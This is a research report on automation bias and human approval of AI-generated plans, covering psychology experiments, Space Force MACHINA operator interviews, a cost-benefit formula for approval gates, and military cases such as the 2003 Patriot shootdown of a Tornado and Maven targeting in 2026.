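The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study let the automation carry out faulty plans even on an aircraft they knew well. Psychologists have studied the same failure, which they call automation bias, in simpler tasks where they control when the machine gives bad advice and count how often people follow it. Automation bias also includes assuming that nothing is wrong because the machine has given no warning.

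### Bad advice and missing warnings

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from a machine. For example, a reviewer might approve an AI planner's request to point a telescope along a satellite's old orbit, even though a radar report on another screen shows that the satellite has moved. People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. If the planner proposes no search for the satellite and the reviewer never opens the radar report, nobody looks for it. An approval gate can catch the bad telescope request but not the missing search, because there is no search request to review.

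Relying on a machine is often sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. If an AI planner is right 98 times in 100 and the reviewer has no other evidence about a plan, approving the plan is reasonable even if it turns out to be bad. The reviewer shows automation bias only if they ignored available evidence against the plan. Counting every bad plan that reviewers approve therefore overstates the bias, because they could not have caught some of them.

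The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

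The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They made these errors even though they guessed that the aid announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The aid still improved performance overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84 for students without it.

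### Why people stop checking

Following advice saves the effort of looking for other evidence. In three later studies, Skitka showed people the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading side by side and told them how reliable each was. Most of the bias disappeared, and people generally followed the more reliable source, although they sometimes preferred acting to doing nothing. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had not looked at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and dismissing it. This suggests that putting independent evidence next to the proposal on an approval screen could reduce the bias.

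People can also look without paying much attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds but missed five in the last. People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and did not rush, so a log of how long reviewers spend on each plan might not show a drop in their attention.

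People catch fewer of a machine's errors when they have several tasks to do at once, according to research reviewed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). The effort they save by relying on the machine doesn't always improve their other work. In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid followed the moving target no more accurately than students without it.

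Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier experiments in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed more often. People searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage, also miss more of them when the targets are rare. Airports respond by inserting fake threats into X-ray images. If a planner produces one bad plan in 500, someone reviewing a plan a minute would see a real fault about once every eight hours. Improving the planner may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the faults that remain.

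Responsibility can also be diffused, as each person assumes that the machine or a colleague has done the checking. In Skitka's experiment, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind.

A second check can still help if the checkers work independently. Two people who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their mistakes were unrelated. Cymek tested pairs of inspectors searching for rare targets in simulated medical images. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching, although the pair still found more targets than one person working alone. Someone at an approval gate is like the second inspector who could see the marks, because the planner's proposed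 answer is already on display.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on automation bias in national security involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to decide from features such as tail shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

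In most rounds, people then received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They also measured how much each person knew about, had heard about and had used AI. The table shows the estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice.

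| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak, in the middle | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn argue that people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot judge it better. The curve showing how often people changed their answers fits that account, but a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice, whose responses to advice rose in accuracy from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. However, only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results at the top of the scale rest on few people.

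### Future officers

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, where a careful person could check the advice by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

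Those percentages include trials with good advice as well as bad. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets had more AI training and experience, but they were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%. The gap remains after the model adjusts for both differences. The model cannot show which part of a cadet's education, if any, was responsible, and the public had taken the survey three years before the cadets.

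Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates people's resistance to advice, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 524 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis uses nearly all of them (516).

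These experiments may overstate how independent people would be at an approval gate. Everyone identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the planner's proposal first. The cadets also had no chance to make errors of omission.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice did not protect everyone from overtrusting it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people identified threats for a drone and then received AI feedback that was actually random. The feedback cut their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to reverse a judgment that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy, which suggests that people resist bad advice more when following it could kill an innocent person. They may resist less when deciding where to point a telescope, since that rarely feels as serious.

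### Experts under pressure

Doctors did worse than survey respondents despite having more expertise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

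In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make people follow bad AI advice more often, but did make them lose more accuracy when they followed it. Time pressure also hurt the performance of people working without AI advice, and having the advice seemed to offset some of that harm. A reviewer with only 98 seconds to judge a telescope plan might therefore gain more from good advice, and be harmed more by bad advice, than one with more time.

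### Good advice that people reject

Human approval also does harm when reviewers reject sound plans, an error researchers call under-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced more than two errors for each one they corrected.

Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did better, missing 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI's help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. A second AI planner that agreed with the first might similarly make a bad sensor plan more convincing.

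Discouraging people from using AI can cause more mistakes than it prevents. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a test in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, even though almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias.

### Training and accountability

Any remedy that slows reviewers down requires more staff. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets and 100 approvals a minute, each second added to a review means between two and three more people on duty to keep everyone at 70% utilisation. The added times below are invented to show the scale of the increase.

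Training people about likely errors adds no time to each review. Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Those who learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed, on average, 2.59 of an automated aid's six bad instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. The training made no difference to errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message.

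General education about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in three of the six cases had diagnostic scores 14 percentage points lower than those who received error-free advice. This shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

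*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested specific warnings on people classifying tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. The warnings made people less likely to follow the AI, but those who used it still made more errors than people working without it. A sensor command could show reviewers real examples of the planner's past mistakes, which should be more useful than a general reminder to be careful.

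Holding people accountable is easy, and military doctrine already does it, but it has had mixed results in experiments. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students who identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, and found that accountability eliminated the extra errors caused by using a less reliable aid. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In a hiring task described by BrainFacts, reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help.

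Naming a responsible officer still helps in investigating a failure and deciding who should answer for it. But if it does make reviewers more careful, it probably does so by making them check more, which may also slow them down.

### Confidence figures and explanations

Reviewers could use a confidence figure to decide which plans need a closer look. The blog Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a review of 74 studies that lists updated confidence levels among the measures that can reduce automation bias. If each figure took two seconds to read, the 1,000-target network would need about five more reviewers on duty.

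In the aircraft experiments, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly finished testing and in 4.6% when it supposedly had not. The label made almost no difference among comparable members of the public. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the label was unrelated to its accuracy, although the cadets' response to it seems sensible. In real use, people who pay attention to confidence figures will do better only if the figures are lower when the planner is likely to be wrong, but a planner that has confused two satellites may still report high confidence in both orbits.

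Explanations take longer to read and do not reliably help people spot bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with a single overall recommendation to 63.9% with explanations added. It reached 66.9% when people also saw separate advice based on each type of data. People accepted more of the good advice, but there was no detectable increase in how much of the bad advice they corrected. If explanations added ten seconds per plan, the large network would need about 24 more reviewers.

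In the Army's experiments on vehicle plans, greater transparency did help people reject bad ones. The difference may be due to how easily people could check what they read. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer of sensor plans can quickly check a single assumption, but not whether the whole schedule is the best one.

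### Slowing down and deciding first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept advice, for example by making them wait or give a reason for their choice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The most effective designs also tended to be the most frustrating, and frustrated reviewers may look for ways around them.

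*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing methods reduced bias. The methods were particularly ineffective among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A compulsory five-second pause would require about 12 more reviewers in the large network, and a reviewer could still wait out the pause without checking the recommendation.

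Having people decide before they see the advice has more support. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less swayed by misleading AI advice if they had first made their own judgment.

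In one version of the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When the AI was wrong, people had started with the right answer in 74% of cases and kept it in 84% of those, so they finished with the right answer about 62% of the time. When the AI was right, its answer differed from theirs in only 11% of cases, and they kept their wrong answer in 41% of those. People resisted more bad advice in this version than in the one where everyone saw the advice, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

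This method is hard to apply to sensor plans because a schedule can be good in many ways, whereas two photographs either match or they don't. A reviewer cannot draw up an alternative schedule for hundreds of sensors, but they could list the three targets they would least like to lose, then check whether the plan covers them. The list would also help with errors of omission, because the reviewer would be looking for targets the planner might have left out.

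If deciding first added a full minute to every review, the large network would need about 143 more people on duty. Making one list per shift would add almost no work, but the list would soon be out of date in a crisis.

### What a gate adds per plan

Whether a gate is worth having depends on the plans that reviewers wrongly reject and the time they take, as well as the errors they catch. Its average value per plan is

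e·h·L − (1 − e)·f·C − D

Here e is the share of plans that are bad, h is the share of bad plans that the reviewer catches, and L is the harm that catching one prevents. The share of good plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects is f, the loss from each wrong rejection is C, and the average loss from the delay that review adds to each plan is D. L, C and D can be in any common unit, such as the value of one routine observation.

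All the numbers in the next table are invented. In every row, the reviewer rejects 5% of good plans, each of those rejections adds a loss of 2, and delay adds a loss of 0.2 per plan.

| Bad plans (e) | Share caught (h) | Harm per bad plan (L) | Harm prevented | Cost of wrong rejections | Delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
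| 0.2% | 100% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.30 |

Human approval is worthwhile when 2% of plans are bad. If a better planner lowers that to 0.2% and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bad plans, the burden of review outweighs the harm it prevents. Even a reviewer who caught every bad plan would leave the value of approval at −0.10. Approval becomes worthwhile again if bad plans would do more harm. With 0.2% of plans bad and 30% of those caught, it breaks even at about 500 units of harm per bad plan and is clearly worthwhile at 1,000.

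The formula also gives a way to judge remedies. If L is 100, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points adds 0.20 per plan when 2% of plans are bad, but only 0.02 when 0.2% are bad. A forced pause that achieved this improvement but increased the loss from delay from 0.2 to 0.4 would break even at the 2% rate and do more harm than good at the 0.2% rate.

Reviewers who behaved like the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would wrongly reject 20.8 good plans for every 9.7 bad ones they stopped. Even if it took no time, their review would prevent more harm than it caused only if a bad plan did more than 2.1 times as much harm as losing a good one.

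The calculation assumes that the reviewer has a safe alternative to a rejected plan. It also treats h and f as independent, though a more suspicious reviewer will probably reject more plans of both kinds. Finally, it leaves out that one error caught at the gate may lead engineers to fix a fault that would have spoiled hundreds of later plans.

A command could estimate e by auditing a sample of plans, and h and f by planting faults that resemble real ones. L is harder to estimate because it depends on what people later do with the observation. For example, a plan that only updates a catalogue could be too minor to review, but its result could be well worth checking before a targeting officer reuses it.

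## What operators say they want to approve

In their 2024 study of MACHINA, Fitzgerald and colleagues report that users wanted people to keep control of priorities. They mention only one operator who wanted final approval of the schedule.

### Seven or eight interviews

The interviewees came from three groups. User-developers test new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. Detachment 1 of the 18th Space Defense Squadron watches for threats to important American and allied satellites, and its members expected to use MACHINA later. The third group operates GEODSS, a worldwide network of telescopes that observes objects in deep space. The one interviewee from GEODSS had 40 years of experience, and the other interviewees had between nine months and 14 years.

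The number of participants is unclear. The text mentions eight (three user-developers, four members of the detachment and one GEODSS operator), but the table of participants lists seven, with only three from the detachment.

Each interview lasted an hour. The researchers asked about the person's mission and hardest tasks, introduced MACHINA, and asked about times the person had to improvise. They then asked how the person would want to work with the software. Recording was not allowed in the detachment's building, so the researchers took handwritten notes there.

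At least two researchers separately read the notes from each interview and listed "cognitive requirements", the mental tasks that operators and software must manage between them. Three researchers then sorted these by how they affected trust. One category covered tasks that people might refuse to hand over at all. The researchers settled disagreements in meetings and ended up with 22 requirements. The paper presents only seven of them, as examples, so the other 15 may include more about approval.

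A sample this small cannot show how common a view is. If one of seven randomly chosen operators wanted final approval, the true share among all operators could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. These seven or eight operators were not chosen at random, and the paper does not report how many of them agreed with each view. They were also discussing a beta system that some had not yet used in their work.

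The lead author belongs to the Space Force, which is developing MACHINA, and the MACHINA team helped arrange access to the interviewees. These ties may have biased the paper's favourable view of how closely the developers had worked with users. The requests for more human control are less suspect because they give the sponsor more work.

### Priorities and final approval

One interviewee said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself." Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may know of political events or changes in a commander's intent that are missing from the software's data. For instance, a diplomatic dispute could suddenly make a satellite much more important without changing its orbital data.

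When another machine sets MACHINA's objectives, the Space Force would need a person to confirm the objectives' priorities or set limits on them in advance to meet the interviewees' wishes.

The operator who wanted final approval wanted it for a similar reason, to adjust the schedule using information from outside the system. But MACHINA keeps rewriting its schedule, so someone would still have to decide which revisions need new approval.

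If operators already control the priorities, how much final approval adds depends on what they know. An operator who knows that one satellite matters more tonight can enter that in a priority field, and if they enter it early, the software can rebuild the whole schedule around it. But there may be no field for the fact that the crew in Hawaii is short-handed, so someone would have to look at the schedule and change it. Final approval could also catch a priority that somebody had entered wrongly.

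Space Force leaders want software to set a different kind of priority. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops*, General Chance Saltzman says analysts are overwhelmed by data and wants software to identify what is "high priority". He was talking about ranking data that sensors have already collected, so he does not directly contradict the interviewees. But that ranking can affect which satellites operators prioritise, because they raise a satellite's priority when they notice something about it. If the software ranks the first sign of a manoeuvre fortieth, a busy operator may never see it, and so would have no reason to use their authority to raise that satellite's priority.

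### Reasons, previews and alerts

Other requests concerned what an approver can see. One interviewee wanted a button to preview a tentative schedule and play it forward, because many observations fail for reasons that users cannot see. Many interviewees also wanted to know the reasons for a schedule, the software's confidence in it and the possible consequences. In experiments, however, explanations have not reliably helped people reject bad advice.

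A preview could be more useful if it let operators test changes. They could move a telescope to another satellite, play their version and the software's proposal forward, and see which targets each one loses.

Operators would also need to know what other sites require. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that operators currently have little or no information about this, although MACHINA plans for the whole network. An operator in Maui could judge the local telescope's part of a schedule but not how a change would affect a site in Colorado. One interviewee suggested that a future version might show each site the other's schedule and let the operators chat.

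The operators interviewed wanted to mark critical observations and be alerted only when one of those was missed, since missed observations are routine and can often wait for the next scheduled attempt. This would take less of their attention, but someone has to know beforehand which observations will matter.

A useful alert also has to indicate the likely cause. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes an alert that tells Reaper drone pilots that their aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft is in a mode that puts speed first and will correct itself. At other times it cannot recover because a lever on the ground is in the wrong position. The pilot has to check other screens to find out which is the case. Similarly, a sensor might miss a satellite because a cloud was passing or because the satellite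 manoeuvred, and only a manoeuvre calls for an immediate search.

### A timeline on a whiteboard

During a group interview, members of the detachment used a whiteboard to draw the display they wanted, a timeline that operators could scroll back to see past observations and forward to see planned ones. Successful observations would appear in green and missed ones in red, with extra highlighting for a critical miss. The timeline would also show when a sensor had been assigned to the target. Clicking on an object might open a window with the telescope's location, the local time and weather there, and the object's history and usual behaviour.

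This display would mainly help with one test of real oversight, which is whether the reviewer has enough information. Several red marks in a row would alert the operator that an orbit estimate might be old, and a bad weather report would give them a reason to question a planned observation.

The timeline would be less useful for revealing neglect, because it cannot show a miss for an observation that nobody scheduled. Suppose a satellite must be observed every two hours, but the planner schedules observations only at hours 0, 2, 4 and 6 in a 24-hour period. If all four succeed, every mark on the timeline is green, even though the next observation is overdue from hour 8 until hour 24. After many operators asked for a measure of how often sensors revisit an object, Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended showing the percentage of time that the target revisit rate is not met. In this example,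 that percentage would be 67%.

Green marks could also mislead if they meant only that the telescope had taken its images. The launches that Harris and colleagues simulated would then have looked successful even in low orbit, where the images were unusable.

The timeline would help less with the other tests. Seeing planned observations early could give reviewers more time, but the design has no countdown to when a telescope can no longer switch targets. The operators wanted to change the schedule as well as view it, which would give them some authority, but the paper describes neither a fallback plan nor a way to reject a whole schedule. The coloured marks would record how the telescopes performed but not whether reviewers caught faults.

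The paper does not test the display, and its having been designed by users is not strong evidence that it would work. Cook and Smallman asked people what information they needed and how quickly, rather than which displays they preferred, because their own earlier research had found that experts' intuitions about displays can be wrong. Eight instructors at an Air Force drone training centre wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once but were willing to look up precise values. An approval screen could likewise show immediately that a plan drops an important target and leave the orbital details a click away.

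### What drone crews and soldiers said

The instructors were among 27 unmanned-vehicle experts whom Cook and Smallman interviewed in 2012. Another 13, from a commercial drone company, used coloured highlighters to divide tasks between people and machines. The five colours ranged from fully human to fully autonomous, with steps in between resembling management by consent and management by exception.

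The 13 experts marked nearly all current tasks as fully human. For a future about 20 years away, in which one person would manage several vehicles and missions, they gave machines much more of the work of detecting and assessing problems. They expected people to stay more involved in choosing a course of action, and human involvement to increase as events became more critical. This resembles the MACHINA users' wish to set priorities themselves while software works out the details.

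The instructions may have influenced participants' preference for more human involvement in critical decisions. The researchers told them that a human supervisor would always be critical and suggested that they consider whether a failure could cause death or injury. Participants also discussed their answers as a group, so the result is not 13 independent opinions.

A 2022 poster from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab describes a larger study that more directly addressed what operators want to approve. The team visited drone crews and intelligence analysts for Smart Sensor, a Pentagon project to let drones carry out surveillance missions autonomously. The four rounds of visits involved 17, 11, 22 and 33 people. The team identified which tasks users preferred to keep manual and how much automation they wanted for the rest, but the poster doesn't list the tasks.

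Operators' main argument for keeping control is that they have knowledge the software lacks. The interviews in *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* by Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece (2014) support this only in part. The 14 US Army soldiers interviewed, all with deployed ISR experience, knew that some drones, which they called "flying lawnmowers", were loud enough for people on the ground to hear. Drone operators were sometimes unaware of the noise, and planning software might not account for it either. But the soldiers had no single system showing where all the aircraft and ground sensors were, and some admitted that they did not know what particular sensors could do. A reviewer with the same gaps might recognise that a drone would give away a patrol but not know that a quieter one was available nearby.

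Engineers may be unable to build what users want, even if they consult them early. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype screen for supervising satellites that steer themselves, developed partly through discussions with members of the Space Force (Guardians). An operator can compare predicted paths, choose one or substitute their own, and set safety limits. The team had hoped to let operators change the weight given to each mission goal during the mission, but the method was not mature enough. Operators instead choose between software agents trained in advance for different goals. Control over priorities, which MACHINA's users particularly wanted, was therefore one of the harder features to provide. The researchers left operator testing of the screen for later work.

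### One Guardian and a thousand objects

Officials have been asking how much of the work to hand over to AI. In February 2025, Seth Whitworth, a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, asked what level of trust would let one Guardian review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects. "I don't know what that number is," Whitworth said, according to Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*. As a lieutenant, Whitworth operated a single satellite while a colleague at the next desk operated another. Whitworth said there would soon be too many satellites to work that way.

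The number of objects a Guardian can oversee depends on time as well as trust. A Guardian who spends 70% of each hour reviewing has 42 minutes to divide among the objects. Ten objects would get about four minutes each, and 20 would get about two. With 1,000 objects, each would get about two and a half seconds, so the Guardian could examine only those that the software flagged.

Pat Biltgen, an AI specialist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, argued at the same event that as AI systems become safer and more effective, a highly distracted person monitoring them could eventually make them less safe. A colleague, Dave Prakash, added that asking Guardians to repeat the AI's work by hand would remove the labour savings, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*. Booz Allen, which hosted the event and sells AI services to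 the US government, stands to profit if the armed forces automate more.

Some operators like the speed too. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part in a two-week Air Force experiment with AI planning tools in Las Vegas, said a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now complete five or six. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the official account that includes his comment, does not include the number of errors the operators caught. Others may need more persuading. In September 2026, Tucker wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions.

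Biltgen's argument is plausible despite the commercial interest, since review can do more harm than good once bad plans are rare enough. But Biltgen offered no error rates, only a hypothetical case in which the lowest-ranked person is alone on duty on Christmas Eve, with too much data and a big red button labeled "Turn off the United States". The command could remove that person, but it could also add a second one or limit what the button does. If the button only returned one telescope to its previous schedule, a tired operator who pressed it at the wrong time would do far less damage.

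## What combat and exercises show about fast approval

Biltgen's example of a distracted supervisor was hypothetical, but people in air defence and targeting have long approved machine recommendations under time pressure. Their mistakes can kill people and lead to inquiries, so their work has left a fuller public record than sensor tasking, where nobody investigates who approved an hour of telescope time on the wrong object.

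Some of this experience applies to sensor plans, because in both kinds of work a person may have only minutes to judge a proposal, has to decide how far to trust the software, and depends on what the screen shows. But one wrong decision to fire can kill an aircrew, while a bad observation often wastes only a little sensor time. The law also requires far more care before an attack than before an observation. Combat can therefore show how well people catch errors when they have little time, but not how much a missed error would matter in a telescope schedule.

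### One minute at a Patriot battery

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The battery queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

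This was management by consent, since the crew launched the missile themselves. But they had very little to check the symbol against.

| Possible check | Why it did not save the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted IFF, which all coalition aircraft used | The battery did not have the codes |
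| The wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery |
| Waiting to see whether the track changed | The army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The battery's IFF check gave the crew no new evidence, because the Patriot's computer already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The computer's other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

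The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A longer review would have helped only because it would have allowed time for this new evidence to arrive. Waiting would also have been frightening, since the crew would have been hit if the symbol was right. A person reviewing a telescope plan may have about as little time (98 seconds in the MACHINA example) but risks only losing an observation by waiting.

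An Australian Army article on The Cove gives a longer interval of three minutes, from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction. Both figures can be correct if the other two minutes include the missile's flight and the time before the crew began to decide.

FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained. The RAF inquiry considered them fully trained, but found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than Iraqi threats or false alarms. More of the same training might have made them faster but no better at questioning what the display showed.

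The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added two specific changes: an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The ministry said in May 2004 that this work was under way. These changes would make a friendly aircraft less likely to look hostile, but would not help a Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft that still looked hostile.

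Improving the crew's side of the decision was largely up to the US Army, which ran its own investigations. The RAF inquiry faulted the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and training, and recommended that British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado (Hansard, 2004). That is fair, but a Patriot also killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile (New Lines Magazine). Both aviators ejected safely. The causes may have been quite different, but 21 years of better technology had not eliminated this kind of mistake.

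### Twenty people instead of two thousand

A Patriot crew judges one track at a time, but a targeting staff may have to judge hundreds of sites a day. American headquarters increasingly use Palantir's Maven Smart System for this work. Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps match them to weapons.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and the test "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

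A hundredfold cut in staff does not measure accuracy. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time moving information between incompatible systems, and replacing them would weaken oversight very little. Others may have caught mistakes while doing that work. For example, someone plotting a coordinate by hand might notice that it lay in the middle of a town.

The number of staff also affects how much review is possible. Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. If a headquarters kept 20 people on duty for 24 hours and they did nothing but review those targets, they would have 480 working hours, or about 29 minutes per target. If three people had to examine each target, each person would have less than ten minutes to do so. With 2,000 people on duty,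 there would be 48 working hours per target.

The real campaign surely involved more than 20 people, so these figures are not estimates of how long anyone spent. A reviewer could make a careful check in 29 minutes if the evidence is already on the screen, but that could be far too little time if they have to request a new satellite image.

Maven has since spread well beyond the corps that spent two years learning to use it. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations) had licences. Newly trained staff might match the corps' speed before they learn to recognise the software's mistakes.

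### Human review in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In a post on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or even days into seconds.

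These statements show that the armed forces used AI in targeting and that their stated policy required people to make the final decision, but not how long those people spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

Former military officials told Albergotti how the military usually vets fixed sites. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a closer check using computer vision, which can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

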